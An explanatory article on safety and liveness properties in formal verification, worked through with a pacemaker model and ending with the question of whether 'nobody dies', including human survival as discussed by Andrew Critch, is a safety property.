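# Safety and liveness properties in formal verification, and whether nonfatality is a safety property

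## What are a system, an execution and a property?

Formal verification is the use of mathematics to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to circuits, communication protocols and control software, often where a fault would be expensive or deadly. The theory distinguishes safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Nonfatality is the requirement that a system cause no death or catastrophe. Whether it is a safety property, as it first appears to be, depends on its exact wording. Wording it exactly requires definitions of a system, an execution and a property.

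Verification starts from a model, which is a mathematical description of how the system behaves, and a specification, which lists what the system must and must not do. The verifier then has to show that the model meets the specification. A system is therefore correct only with respect to a specification, as Baier and Katoen (2008) point out in *Principles of Model Checking*. The verifier can use a proof or model checking, an exhaustive search in which a program visits every state the model can reach. A tester runs the system on only a small sample of its possible inputs, and so can find errors but cannot show that there are none.

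A small program from the same textbook illustrates the difference. Three processes run side by side and share a number x, which starts somewhere between 0 and 200. The first process adds 1 whenever x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 whenever x equals 200. The requirement is that x stays between 0 and 200. The program can violate it even though every process checks x before changing it, because another process can change x between the check and the change. Suppose x is 200 and the second process checks that x is above 0. Before it subtracts, the third process checks x and resets it to 0. The second process then subtracts 1, and x becomes −1. A tester could run this program for a long time without hitting that order of steps. A model checker tries every order, finds this one, and returns it as a counterexample, which is a run of the system,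 or the first part of one, that shows the requirement is false.

### States and transitions

A state is a snapshot of the system at one moment. A traffic light's state is its current colour, and a program's state is the value of every variable plus the program's current position in the code. A transition is a step from one state to the next. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) describes a system by a set S of states, a relation R that pairs each state with its possible successors, and an initial state s₀. Pnueli remarks that this description also fits programs that drive robots, engineering systems in general and even biological systems, as long as they change in discrete steps.

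An example of a system is a patient with an unreliable heart and a pacemaker. Time advances in ticks, and at each tick the heart either beats or misses. A variable c counts the ticks since the last beat, so a beat sets c to 0 and a miss raises it by 1. The patient is dead when c reaches 3, a number chosen to keep the model small, with no basis in cardiology. The pacemaker may command a pulse at any tick. One tick later, the pulse makes the heart beat, even if it would otherwise have missed. A second variable, p, is 1 while a pulse is pending and 0 otherwise. Both variables start at 0.

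A state of this system is a pair (c, p), and there are eight of them:

| State (c, p) | Situation | Possible next states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | heart has just beaten, no pulse pending | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | heart has just beaten, pulse pending | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | one miss, no pulse pending | (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0), (2, 1) |
| (1, 1) | one miss, pulse pending | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
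| (2, 0) | two misses, no pulse pending | (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0), (3, 1) |
| (2, 1) | two misses, pulse pending | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
| (3, 0) | dead | (3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | dead, pulse pending | (3, 1) |

The two states with c = 3 are the fatal states. Each is absorbing, meaning that it leads only to itself, so a system that enters it never leaves.

Because a pulse arrives one tick after the command, the pacemaker can act too late. If it waits until (2, 0) to command a pulse and the heart misses again, the system moves to (3, 1), where the patient is dead and the pulse has not yet arrived. A command at (1, 0) comes in time, because the worst state that can follow is (2, 1), and every transition from there leads back to c = 0.

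Most rows of the table allow several next states, and the model does not specify which one follows. The next state depends partly on the heart and partly on the pacemaker. Baier and Katoen recommend this kind of open choice, called nondeterminism, for representing an unpredictable environment, but they warn that the model then contains no information about likelihood. Three misses in a row are possible in this model, but it does not show how often they happen.

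### Executions

An execution is one possible run of the system. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) write it as an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ …, in which the system reaches each state after s₀ in a single step from the previous one. If a run stops, they repeat its final state for ever, so the same definition covers programs that should halt and programs, such as operating systems, that should not. Eight states allow infinitely many executions, since the heart can beat and miss in infinitely many patterns.

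Without a pacemaker p stays at 0, and only four states remain in play: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). If the heart misses three times running, the count goes c = 0, 1, 2, 3 and the patient dies. Written out in full, the fatal execution is

(0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0), …

A finite prefix is the first part of an execution, up to some step. The first four states above form a finite prefix that already contains the death. Prefixes matter because an observer of a running system only ever sees a finite prefix of its execution. After a thousand ticks, the observer has seen 1,001 states, and many different executions may begin with them.

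A state is reachable if some finite prefix starts in the initial state and ends in that state. If the pacemaker's behavior is unconstrained, all eight states are reachable.

### Properties

A requirement divides all conceivable sequences of states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In verification theory, a property is the set of acceptable sequences. For example, the property "the patient never dies" is the set of all sequences in which the patient never dies. This definition does not depend on any particular language. A system has a property if every one of its executions belongs to the set. If E(M) is the set of executions of the model M and P is the property, the condition is E(M) ⊆ P.

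A system has a property only if every one of its executions does. Without a pacemaker, the patient has many executions in which the heart never misses three times in a row, but the system lacks the property "the patient never dies" because the fatal execution is also one of its executions. It also lacks the property "the patient eventually dies", because the heart may beat at every tick. A system can therefore fail both a requirement and its opposite, which no single execution can do.

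The table lets the pacemaker command pulses at any time. An engineer who fixes a rule for when it must do so removes some executions and adds none. Any property P that held before still holds, because the remaining executions are all in P. Baier and Katoen prove this and the converse, that if a second system has every property of a first, then every observable run of the second is also a run of the first.

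Some requirements concern only single states. An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. For the patient without a pacemaker, "p = 0" is an invariant and "c < 3" is not. When the number of states is finite, a computer can check whether a condition is an invariant by graph search. It starts from the initial state, follows every transition, keeps a list of the states it has visited and checks the condition in each. For "c < 3", it would go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), find that the condition fails in the last state, and return that path as the counterexample.

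### Four temporal operators

People cannot write out an infinite set of infinite sequences, so they usually specify a property by a formula that is true of exactly the sequences in it, as Alpern and Schneider note in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986). Temporal logic supplies such formulas. Pnueli introduced it to the study of programs in 1977, adapting a logic of tenses that Nicholas Rescher and Alasdair Urquhart had studied. Earlier work had reasoned about programs with an explicit clock, which Pnueli found more powerful than necessary. Temporal logic replaces the clock with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

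Let φ and ψ be conditions that are true or false in a state. Four operators suffice for most of what follows.

- **Always**, G φ: φ holds in every state of the execution.
- **Eventually**, F φ: φ holds in at least one state, which may be the initial one.
- **Infinitely often**, GF φ: however far the execution has gone, φ will hold again. Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, spells this out: for every position k there is a later position j at which φ holds.
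- **Until**, φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before that point.

To see them at work, compare the fatal execution with one in which the pacemaker saves the patient. In the second, the heart misses twice, the pacemaker commands a pulse at c = 1, and the heart then beats normally for ever: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0), …

| Formula | In words | Fatal execution | Rescue |
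| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G (c < 3) | the patient never dies | false | true |
| F (c = 3) | the patient eventually dies | true | false |
| GF (c = 0) | the heart beats again and again, without end | false | true |
| (c < 2) U (p = 1) | a pulse becomes pending, and until then c stays below 2 | false | true |

Exactly one of the first two formulas holds on any execution of this system, since "never dead" means the same as "not eventually dead". The last formula, (c < 2) U (p = 1), uses until, which requires its right-hand condition to come true at some point. An execution in which the patient's heart beats at every tick and the pacemaker never has to act therefore violates it.

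The first and third formulas agree on every execution of the model, including the two in the table, because a count that never returns to 0 climbs to 3, and a dead patient's count never returns to 0. They are still different properties. The sequence (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), … satisfies G (c < 3) but violates GF (c = 0). The model cannot produce this sequence, because c must change at every tick after a first miss, but a property is a set of conceivable sequences, whether or not a particular system can produce them.

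Operators also combine. Pnueli was especially interested in requirements of the form "whenever φ happens, ψ happens eventually", for example that an operating system eventually grants every request it receives. With an arrow for "if … then", this becomes G (φ → F ψ). A pacemaker engineer might write G (p = 1 → F (c = 0)), meaning that every pending pulse eventually brings a beat. The execution (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), (3, 1), … violates this formula, even though the pulse is designed to reset c. The command came too late, and the pulse stays pending for ever because the patient is already dead. Finding such surprises is a large part of the practical value of writing requirements formally. Baier and Katoen report that when engineers formalised the requirements for a subset of a telephone protocol, the ISDN user part, they found that 55% of the original informal requirements were inconsistent.

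### Nonfatality, and what a proof is about

"Nonfatality" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Here it means the requirement that a system cause no death or catastrophe, whatever the exact wording. For the patient with the pacemaker, the simplest wording is G (c < 3). This formula doesn't mention causation, so any death violates it, whether the pacemaker did something wrong or the heart simply gave out. A requirement that covers only deaths the pacemaker causes would have to be written differently.

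Baier and Katoen distinguish verification, which checks whether the model meets the formula, from validation, which checks whether the model and the formula match the system and the requirement that people had in mind. A model checker can do verification mechanically, but validation takes human judgement. If that judgement is mistaken, a correct proof can still prove the wrong statement.

A proof applies only to the model. For example, a proof of G (c < 3) for a particular pacemaker rule covers the eight states and twenty transitions in the table, but not a flat battery or a pulse that fails to make the heart beat, because the model contains neither.

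## What separates a safety property from a liveness property?

A violation of a safety property happens at a definite step of an execution and nothing later can undo it, whereas no step reveals a violation of a liveness property, because the required event could still come. In the pacemaker model, "c never reaches 2" is a safety property because an observer who sees c = 2 knows at once that it has failed. "The heart beats infinitely often", GF (c = 0), is a liveness property because, however long the heart has been silent, the finite prefix seen so far can still be extended to a sequence with infinitely many beats.

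The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the two terms in 1977 with informal definitions. The exact definitions date from 1984 and 1985.

### The origin of the terms

Lamport began writing algorithms for several cooperating processes in 1973 and soon learned how easy it was to get them wrong. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that his starting point for proving them correct was a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd about single-process programs. Floyd proved two properties of such a program, partial correctness and termination. Partial correctness means that a program started on acceptable input can stop only with the correct output. Termination means that it eventually stops. A program that runs forever and produces nothing is partially correct, so a user normally wants both properties.

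Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed broader versions of Floyd's two requirements. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called these broader versions safety and liveness properties. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen.

In his first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. Lamport proved that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, so the producer never writes to a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. This is true even of an execution in which only the producer ever gets a turn, so that it fills the buffer and then waits for ever. But the consumer never receives a message in that execution. A proof that messages eventually arrive must therefore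 exclude executions that neglect one of the processes, which Lamport's proof about n did not need to do.

Lamport took both names from Petri nets, which are diagrams of concurrent systems in which tokens move between places. The technical term "safety" therefore did not come from the study of accidents or injuries. A Petri net is safe if no place ever holds more than one token, which is one particular safety property. A net is live if each of its transitions could still occur in some continuation, whatever has happened so far. That condition depends on alternative futures rather than on a single execution, so it is not a liveness property in Lamport's sense, a mismatch he warned of in a 1977 footnote.

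### Lamport's definition of 1984

Lamport made safety precise in 1984, in lecture notes for a course on distributed systems. Alpern, Demers and Schneider (1985), in *Safety without Stuttering*, restate his definition in symbols. Let σ = s₀ s₁ s₂ … be an infinite sequence of states, and let σ[..i] be its finite prefix s₀ … sᵢ. By Lamport's definition, P is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∈ P ⇔ for every i ≥ 0, σ[..i] sᵢ sᵢ sᵢ … ∈ P

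The sequence on the right is σ frozen at step i, with the state sᵢ repeated forever. For a safety property, a sequence must satisfy the property exactly when all its frozen versions do. "Eventually p = 1" fails this test. If p first becomes 1 at step 5, the sequence satisfies the property, but the version frozen at step 0 does not.

Lamport's definition does not count the requirement that a clock advance at every step as a safety property. This is strange, because the requirement clearly rules out a bad thing, namely a step at which the clock does not advance. But freezing any execution stops the clock, so even a correct execution has frozen versions that violate the requirement. The difficulty arises only for requirements that are sensitive to stuttering, which is the repetition of a state. Lamport set those aside because a detailed description of a system may take several steps where a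 coarse description takes one, and the coarse state stays the same in the meantime.

Alpern and his co-authors agreed with Lamport that only requirements indifferent to stuttering, or repeated states, are of real interest in verifying programs. But they called this a religious issue and wrote that "A formalization of safety should serve many faiths." Their definition covers the clock, and they proved that it includes everything Lamport's does and agrees with his on every property indifferent to stuttering. In the patient's model, each step is one tick of time, so a requirement that counts ticks is sensitive to repeated states and needs the broader definition.

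### The definitions of 1985

The broader definition of safety, and the first formal definition of liveness, appeared in *Defining Liveness*. Let S be the set of states, S^ω the set of all infinite sequences of states, and S* the set of all finite ones. Writing two sequences side by side joins them, so αβ is α followed by β. For Alpern and Schneider, P is a safety property if and only if

∀σ ∈ S^ω: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ S^ω: σ[..i]β ∉ P

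| Symbols | In words |
| --- | --- |
| ∀σ ∈ S^ω | Take any infinite sequence of states σ. |
| σ ∉ P ⇒ | If σ violates P, then |
| ∃i ≥ 0 | there is a step i |
| ∀β ∈ S^ω | such that, whatever infinite sequence β comes next, |
| σ[..i]β ∉ P | the part of σ up to step i, followed by β, still violates P. |

P is a liveness property if and only if

∀α ∈ S*: ∃β ∈ S^ω: αβ ∈ P

P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α can be continued by some infinite sequence β so that the whole sequence αβ satisfies P.

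The definition of safety requires the bad thing to be identifiable at some step i and irremediable, meaning that no continuation β repairs it. Otherwise the bad thing can be anything, and it need not be visible in a single state. For example, first-come-first-served service is a safety property, but an observer must remember the order of the requests to catch a violation. *Defining Safety and Liveness*, an online explanation of the paper, gives the example "if x = 0, then x = 1 three steps later", which an observer can check only by looking at several states. Invariants are the safety properties that an observer can check one state at a time. According to Lamport, any safety property can be turned into an invariant by adding variables to the program that record what matters about the past.

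The good thing in a liveness property need not be a single event. For starvation freedom, which requires that a process make progress infinitely often, the good thing is an infinite collection of events, so no finite prefix contains all of it.

In both definitions β ranges over all sequences of states, including those the system cannot produce. In the model, the heart never beats again once the patient is dead, but GF (c = 0) is still a liveness property because the definition allows any continuation of the fatal prefix, such as (0, 0) repeated for ever. Whether a property is safety or liveness depends on the property and the set of states, not on the transitions of a particular system.

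Alpern and Schneider argue that no broader definition of liveness would be reasonable. If some finite sequence α had no continuation in P, then α would be a bad thing that P forbids, and P would be at least partly a safety property.

Alpern and Schneider considered two narrower definitions of liveness. Uniform liveness requires a single continuation β that satisfies P after every finite prefix α. This excludes the requirement "if A holds at the start, then from some point on B always holds; otherwise, from some point on B never holds", because the β needed depends on whether A holds at the start. Absolute liveness, which A. P. Sistla proposed, requires that P contain at least one sequence and that every sequence in P still satisfy P after any finite prefix is put in front of it. This excludes "every request eventually receives service", because a sequence with no requests and no service satisfies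 that requirement but violates it once a request is put in front. Alpern and Schneider thought that both excluded requirements were plainly liveness properties. They also admitted that nobody can prove such a definition correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined concepts.

### Standard examples

Most of the following classifications come from *Defining Liveness*. A critical section is a part of a program that only one process may execute at a time. In a deadlock, processes wait for one another and none can continue.

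| Requirement | Class | The bad or good thing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual exclusion | safety | bad: two processes are in their critical sections at once |
| Deadlock freedom | safety | bad: a deadlock |
| Partial correctness | safety | bad: the program stops with a wrong result after a permitted start |
| Non-termination | safety | bad: the program halts |
| Termination | liveness | good: the program completes its final instruction |
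| Starvation freedom | liveness | good: the process makes progress again and again |
| Guaranteed service | liveness | good: each request receives service |
| Until | neither | bad: the first condition fails too early; good: the second condition comes true |
| Total correctness | neither | bad: a wrong result; good: the program stops |

Non-termination is the requirement that a program, such as an operating system, never halt. Rival (2025), in *Traces Properties*, a lecture at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, classifies it as a safety property. The bad thing it rules out is the program reaching a state from which it can take no further step. An observer can identify that moment, and no continuation removes it from the execution. Termination, by contrast, can't fail at any particular step, because a program that has not halted yet may halt at the next one. Some accounts list non-termination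 as a liveness property, and it sounds like one because it keeps the program going.

This classification assumes that the state shows whether the program has halted. If the only sign of halting is that the final state repeats forever, then "the program never halts" means that the state changes infinitely often. No finite prefix violates that requirement, because a state that has repeated a thousand times may still change, so in this case non-termination is a liveness property. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider avoid the ambiguity with a condition called Done, which is true exactly in the states where the program has terminated.

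Total correctness is partial correctness together with termination. It is not a liveness property, because a program can violate it at a definite moment by stopping with a wrong result. It is not a safety property either, because a program can also violate it by running forever, with no definite moment of failure.

### Closed and dense sets

The two definitions can be restated compactly in topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and limits. Alpern and Schneider credit this restatement to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. Two sequences are near each other if they agree for a long time before they differ. All the infinite sequences that begin with a given finite prefix form a basic open set, and any union of basic open sets is an open set. A set is closed if the sequences outside it form an open set, and dense if it shares at least one sequence with every nonempty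 open set.

In these terms, the safety properties are exactly the closed sets. If P is a safety property, each sequence that violates P has a prefix after which every continuation also violates P, so the basic open set for that prefix lies outside P. The complement of P is the union of these basic open sets, so it is open and P is closed. By the same reasoning in reverse, every closed set is a safety property. The liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, because a liveness property contains at least one continuation of every finite prefix and therefore has a member in every basic open set.

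A safety property is a closed set of executions, so it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. For each n, there is an execution in which the patient's heart beats normally for n ticks before a pulse becomes pending, and this execution satisfies F (p = 1). As n grows, these executions converge to one in which the heart beats normally forever and no pulse is ever pending. That limit violates F (p = 1), so F (p = 1) is not a safety property.

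It also follows from the topology that the union and intersection of two safety properties are safety properties. The union of two liveness properties is a liveness property, but their intersection may not be, and Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for that reason. The complement of a property in either class may not be in the same class. The only property in both classes is S^ω, the set of all sequences, which every system has, so a requirement that rules out any sequence can belong to at most one of them.

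### The decomposition theorem

The until operator and total correctness each combine a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology to construct both, but the definitions alone are enough to prove the result.

The safety part is the closure of P, written cl(P). It contains every sequence whose finite prefixes can each be extended to a sequence in P. Every sequence in P qualifies, so P ⊆ cl(P). The closure is a safety property because any sequence outside it has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a sequence in P. Every other sequence with that prefix is also outside cl(P), so the violation is irremediable once the prefix has occurred.

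The sequences in cl(P) but not in P, written cl(P) − P, violate P without ever showing it in a finite prefix. The liveness part L consists of all sequences except those:

L = S^ω − (cl(P) − P)

A sequence in both cl(P) and L is in cl(P) but not in cl(P) − P, so it is in P. Conversely, every sequence in P is in both cl(P) and L, so P = cl(P) ∩ L.

It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L, since L contains P. If α has no continuation in P, then none of its continuations is in cl(P). L contains every sequence outside cl(P), so it contains all of these continuations.

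The construction can be applied to the patient formula (c < 2) U (p = 1), which requires a pulse to become pending at some point and c to stay below 2 until then. A finite prefix rules this out only if c has reached 2 and no pulse has been pending up to and including that state. The closure therefore requires c to stay below 2 for as long as no pulse has been pending, but allows a pulse never to come. The sequences in the closure that violate the formula are those in which c stays below 2 and p stays 0 for ever. L excludes exactly these, so L is F (p = 1 or c ≥ 2).

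Alpern and Schneider give a simpler liveness part for until. It requires that the second condition eventually come true, which here is F (p = 1). This property differs from L but has the same intersection with the closure.

| Execution | Closure | L | F (p = 1) | (c < 2) U (p = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 0), … | true | true | true | true |
| Pulse too late: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), … | false | true | true | false |
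| Death without a pulse: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), … | false | true | false | false |
| Steady heart, no pulse: (0, 0), (0, 0), … | true | false | false | false |

The last column is true exactly where the closure and L are both true. It is also true exactly where the closure and F (p = 1) are both true, so the liveness part is not unique. L is the weakest choice because it excludes only the sequences that any liveness part would have to exclude.

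Alpern and Schneider report that Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck (1985) classified "until" as a liveness property because of the inference rules for proving it. Alpern and Schneider disagreed because the first condition can fail before the second comes true, which is a bad thing that happens at an identifiable step.

### Two liveness properties are also enough

*Defining Liveness* also proves that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. This is a reason not to read too much into a decomposition.

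The proof is short. Pick two different states a and b. Let A be the set of sequences that end with a repeated for ever, and B the set of those that end with b repeated for ever. Both are liveness properties, since any finite sequence can be followed by endless a's or endless b's. Adding more sequences to a liveness property leaves it a liveness property, so P ∪ A and P ∪ B are liveness properties too. No sequence ends in both ways, so A ∩ B is empty, and

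(P ∪ A) ∩ (P ∪ B) = P ∪ (A ∩ B) = P

Any property P can be written as an intersection of liveness properties, even mutual exclusion, which is clearly a safety property. Writing a requirement this way therefore does not make it a liveness property, or even show that it has a liveness part in any useful sense. *Defining Safety and Liveness* leaves open whether the result has any theoretical or practical significance.

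The decomposition into safety and liveness is more informative than the one into P ∪ A and P ∪ B. The closure is the smallest safety property that contains P, so it excludes every execution that a finite prefix can show to violate P. If the closure of P equals P, P is a safety property and needs no liveness part. The sets P ∪ A and P ∪ B depend on an arbitrary choice of a and b, and they don't help anyone prove that a system has P.

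### Why the two classes need different proofs

Lamport separated safety from liveness in 1977 because the techniques for proving them are quite different. A safety proof normally uses an invariance argument, which shows that some condition holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it excludes the bad thing. A liveness proof uses a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity, such as a natural number, keeps decreasing until the good thing happens and cannot decrease forever.

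Rival applies both to a program that adds up n numbers. The program keeps a counter i and a running total s, which both start at 0, and each pass through its loop adds the next number to s and 1 to i. Before the first pass, s equals the sum of the first i numbers, and each pass preserves this equality. When the loop ends, i equals n, so s is the correct sum, which proves partial correctness. But this argument would still hold if the loop never ended. To prove termination, Rival uses a quantity that is essentially n − i, which drops by 1 with each pass and can't go below 0.

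For ten years, only experience supported the link between safety and liveness and the two kinds of argument. Alpern and Schneider proved it for a large class of properties in the journal version of *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1987). They specified a property by a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an execution one state at a time and moves between its own states, some of which are marked as accepting. It accepts an execution if it visits accepting states infinitely often. It can reject one either by having no move for the state it has just read or by never visiting an accepting state after some point.

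The automaton for mutual exclusion has a single accepting state and no transition for when two processes are in their critical sections at once. The automaton for starvation freedom has two states. It goes to a waiting state when the process requests entry to its critical section, and back to an accepting state when the process enters. It always has a transition available, so it rejects only if the process waits forever.

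This leads to a mechanical test. The test first removes every state of the automaton from which no accepting state is reachable. It then makes all the remaining states accepting, so that the automaton rejects a sequence only when it has no available move. If the modified automaton accepts the same sequences as the original, the property is a safety property. If it accepts every sequence, the property is a liveness property. The test leaves the mutual exclusion automaton unchanged and makes the starvation freedom automaton accept every sequence.

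The same structure determines what a proof must contain. Alpern and Schneider extracted from a deterministic automaton the conditions that a program must meet. Some ensure that the automaton always has a move, and these are proved by an invariance argument. Others ensure that it never stays in non-accepting states forever, and proving these requires a quantity that decreases. A safety property needs only an invariance argument, while a liveness property needs the decreasing quantity and usually some invariants as well, to establish which states the program can be in while it waits. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982) also used safety properties as steps in liveness proofs.

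A finite prefix is enough to refute a safety property, but only an infinite execution can refute a liveness property. Rival gives the example of a user waiting for a program that has not returned. The user could interrupt it and conclude that it never terminates, or wait for more minutes, hours or years, but neither would prove nontermination.

### The difficulty of classifying a requirement

Naumovich and Clarke (2000) argue in *Classifying Properties* that the distinction is hard to use because the informal definitions are unreliable and applying the formal ones can take "significant mathematical insight". In one of their examples, a program opens a socket, an endpoint for network communication. "The program creates a socket" is a liveness property, but "The program creates a socket before it accesses the disk" is a safety property, although creating the socket still looks like the good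 thing. The second property forbids accessing the disk before creating a socket, and an execution that does neither satisfies it.

A small change of scope can have the same effect. "Event e never happens" is a safety property. "Event e never happens in an execution that runs forever" is a liveness property, and it permits e in executions that end. After any finite prefix, the program can still satisfy this second requirement, by stopping if e has happened or by continuing without e if it hasn't.

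The automaton test of 1987 removes the need for insight, but only if the requirement is already expressed as an automaton. Naumovich and Clarke call the test cumbersome for requirements in other notations because an engineer would have to translate them first. They instead classify requirements by whether they describe finite sequences of events, infinite ones or both, and whether they apply to executions that end, those that do not, or all executions. Of the six useful combinations, one contains only safety properties and three contain only liveness properties. The other two, which cover requirements on all executions, contain safety properties, liveness properties and properties that are neither. "Event e never happens in any execution" belongs to one of these two, so classifying even this simple prohibition takes further work.

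Naumovich and Clarke also object to the name "safety property", because it suggests that these are the requirements a system must meet to be safe. A system that never answers a request for service may be unsafe, yet the requirement that it eventually answer is a liveness property. Conversely, first-come-first-served is a safety property even if serving requests out of order would harm no one.

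## Is "nobody dies" a safety property?

"Nobody dies" is a safety property if it means that everyone is alive in every state of every execution. That requirement is an invariant, and every invariant is a safety property. An execution can violate it only by reaching a state in which someone is dead, and every continuation of the finite prefix ending in that state also contains the death. Rival proves that staying in any given set of states P is a safety property. Suppose that every finite prefix of a sequence can be extended to a sequence that stays in P. Each state of the original sequence appears in one of those prefixes, so each state is in P. A sequence that leaves P must therefore have a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a sequence that stays in P.

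For the patient with the pacemaker, the formula is G (c < 3). For a group of people, the state records who is alive, and the formula becomes G (everyone in the group is alive). Both are safety properties, regardless of the size of the group or the cause of death.

Classifying "nobody dies" also doesn't show whether any system satisfies it. People die of old age, so a realistic model that runs long enough violates the property whatever the machine does. Limiting the requirement to deaths the machine causes would avoid this, but would require a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so the simple answer above may no longer hold.

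### The past and the absorbing state

"Always alive" is a safety property because the past cannot change. An execution that contains a death will always contain it, however the execution continues. This reason is easy to confuse with the fact that the dead do not come back to life. The model expresses that fact by making the fatal states absorbing, but "always alive" would be a safety property even if they were not.

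To check this, suppose that doctors can resuscitate the patient, and add a transition from (3, 0) to (0, 0). The state (3, 0) is no longer absorbing. One possible execution is now

(0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), …

It still violates G (c < 3), because c was 3 at one point and later good health does not remove that state from the sequence.

Whether death is absorbing depends on the model, and it affects how an observer can detect a violation. If death is absorbing, an observer can detect it by looking at the patient once at any later time. If the patient can be resuscitated, an observer who looks only at every tenth tick could miss the death. The requirement is a safety property in both models, but the observer has to watch every state if resuscitation is possible.

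### Alive infinitely often

The weaker requirement GF (c < 3) means that the patient is alive infinitely often. It is a liveness property because repeating (0, 0) forever after any finite prefix, even one that ends in death, satisfies it. The model does not have to allow this continuation.

If death is absorbing, however, the two requirements agree on every execution of the model. A patient who is always alive is alive infinitely often, and a patient who is dead at some step stays dead and so is alive only finitely often.

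| Sequence | Always alive | Alive infinitely often | Possible if death is absorbing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alive for ever | true | true | yes |
| alive, then dead for ever | false | false | yes |
| alive, dead once, then alive for ever | false | true | no |
| alive and dead by turns, for ever | false | true | no |

The requirements differ only on the last two rows, which the model rules out. To prove that the patient is alive infinitely often, a verifier can therefore prove G (c < 3) instead, using an invariance argument that needs no decreasing quantity. GF (c < 3) is still not a safety property, because that classification does not depend on the model.

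Lamport points out in the lesson *Session 9 Liveness* (last updated in 2024) that a condition holds "infinitely often" in a finite run exactly when it holds in the last state, because that state repeats forever. In such a run, "alive infinitely often" therefore means alive at the end, while "always alive" means alive throughout.

### The trap in the name

"The patient stays alive" is a safety property, despite what the word "liveness" suggests. "The patient eventually dies", written F (c = 3), is a liveness property, because no finite prefix can violate it. However long the patient has lived so far, there is a continuation in which the patient dies.

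The standard example closest to staying alive is non-termination. Dying corresponds to termination, and in both cases the bad thing happens at an identifiable moment.

Alpern and Schneider call a finite prefix live for a property if some continuation of it satisfies the property, and they quote Cicero in a footnote: "While there's life there's hope." The saying is literally true of "always alive", whose live prefixes are exactly those in which the patient has been alive throughout. But a liveness property requires every finite prefix to be live, including those that contain a death, so "always alive" is not a liveness property.

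Non-termination is a safety property only if the state shows whether the program has halted. Likewise, "nobody dies" is a safety property only if the model includes a sign of death that an observer can recognise when it appears. Suppose a modeller leaves out the fatal states and defines death as the heart stopping and never beating again. "The patient does not die" then means that the heart beats infinitely often, GF (c = 0), which is a liveness property. The pacemaker model avoids this by counting the patient as dead when c reaches 3.

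### Human survival as a region of state space

The same classification applies to the survival of humanity. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in similar terms in a 2020 podcast interview about his paper with David Krueger on the risk of human extinction from AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he says that "existential safety is humanity doesn't crash". Humans exist in some states of the world and not in others, and the aim is to stay in the states where they do. He compares this to a car that has to stay on the road without overheating.

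Critch doesn't use the term "safety property", but a requirement to stay within a region of state space is an invariant, and so a safety property. The region is easier to define because he counts only extinction as existential risk, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition also covers futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Critch prefers the narrower meaning because people can agree more easily on whether humans exist than on which futures are as bad as extinction. He admits that some cases are unclear, such as a future in which people have become computer uploads. Deciding such a case moves the region's boundary, but staying inside remains a safety property as long as each state is clearly inside or outside.

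Critch also says that many ways of destroying the world would play out over years, unlike a car accident, and could involve many parties, none of them clearly at fault. Nonfatality is still a safety property in these cases, because even a slow extinction has a first state in which no humans are left. But the classification is less useful, because nobody would be there to detect the violation at that state. A useful warning would have to come much earlier, before extinction became unavoidable. Critch adds that it is mathematically harder to make many independent systems respect a constraint than to make one system do so, so a requirement with a simple logical form can still be very hard to meet.

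### Does survival require good things to happen?

The main objection to calling "nobody dies" a safety property is that staying alive requires good things to keep happening, not just the absence of bad events. A patient repeatedly needs heartbeats, air and food, and requirements that good things happen are supposed to be liveness properties.

The pacemaker shows what is wrong with this argument. Suppose an engineer requires that, after a first miss, a pulse eventually becomes pending:

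G (c = 1 → F (p = 1))

This is a liveness property, and it doesn't guarantee that the patient survives. In the execution (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), (3, 1), … a pulse becomes pending after the first miss, but the patient dies at the same tick. The formula would also hold if the pulse came a thousand ticks later.

The patient needs a pulse in time. Write F≤k φ for "φ holds now or within the next k ticks". The engineer can then require

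G (c = 1 → F≤1 (p = 1))

so that a pulse is pending at most one tick after any state with c = 1. This is a bounded response requirement, meaning that an action must follow a request within a stated time. It is a safety property. If c is 1 and no pulse is pending then or at the next tick, the deadline has passed, and a later pulse doesn't change that.

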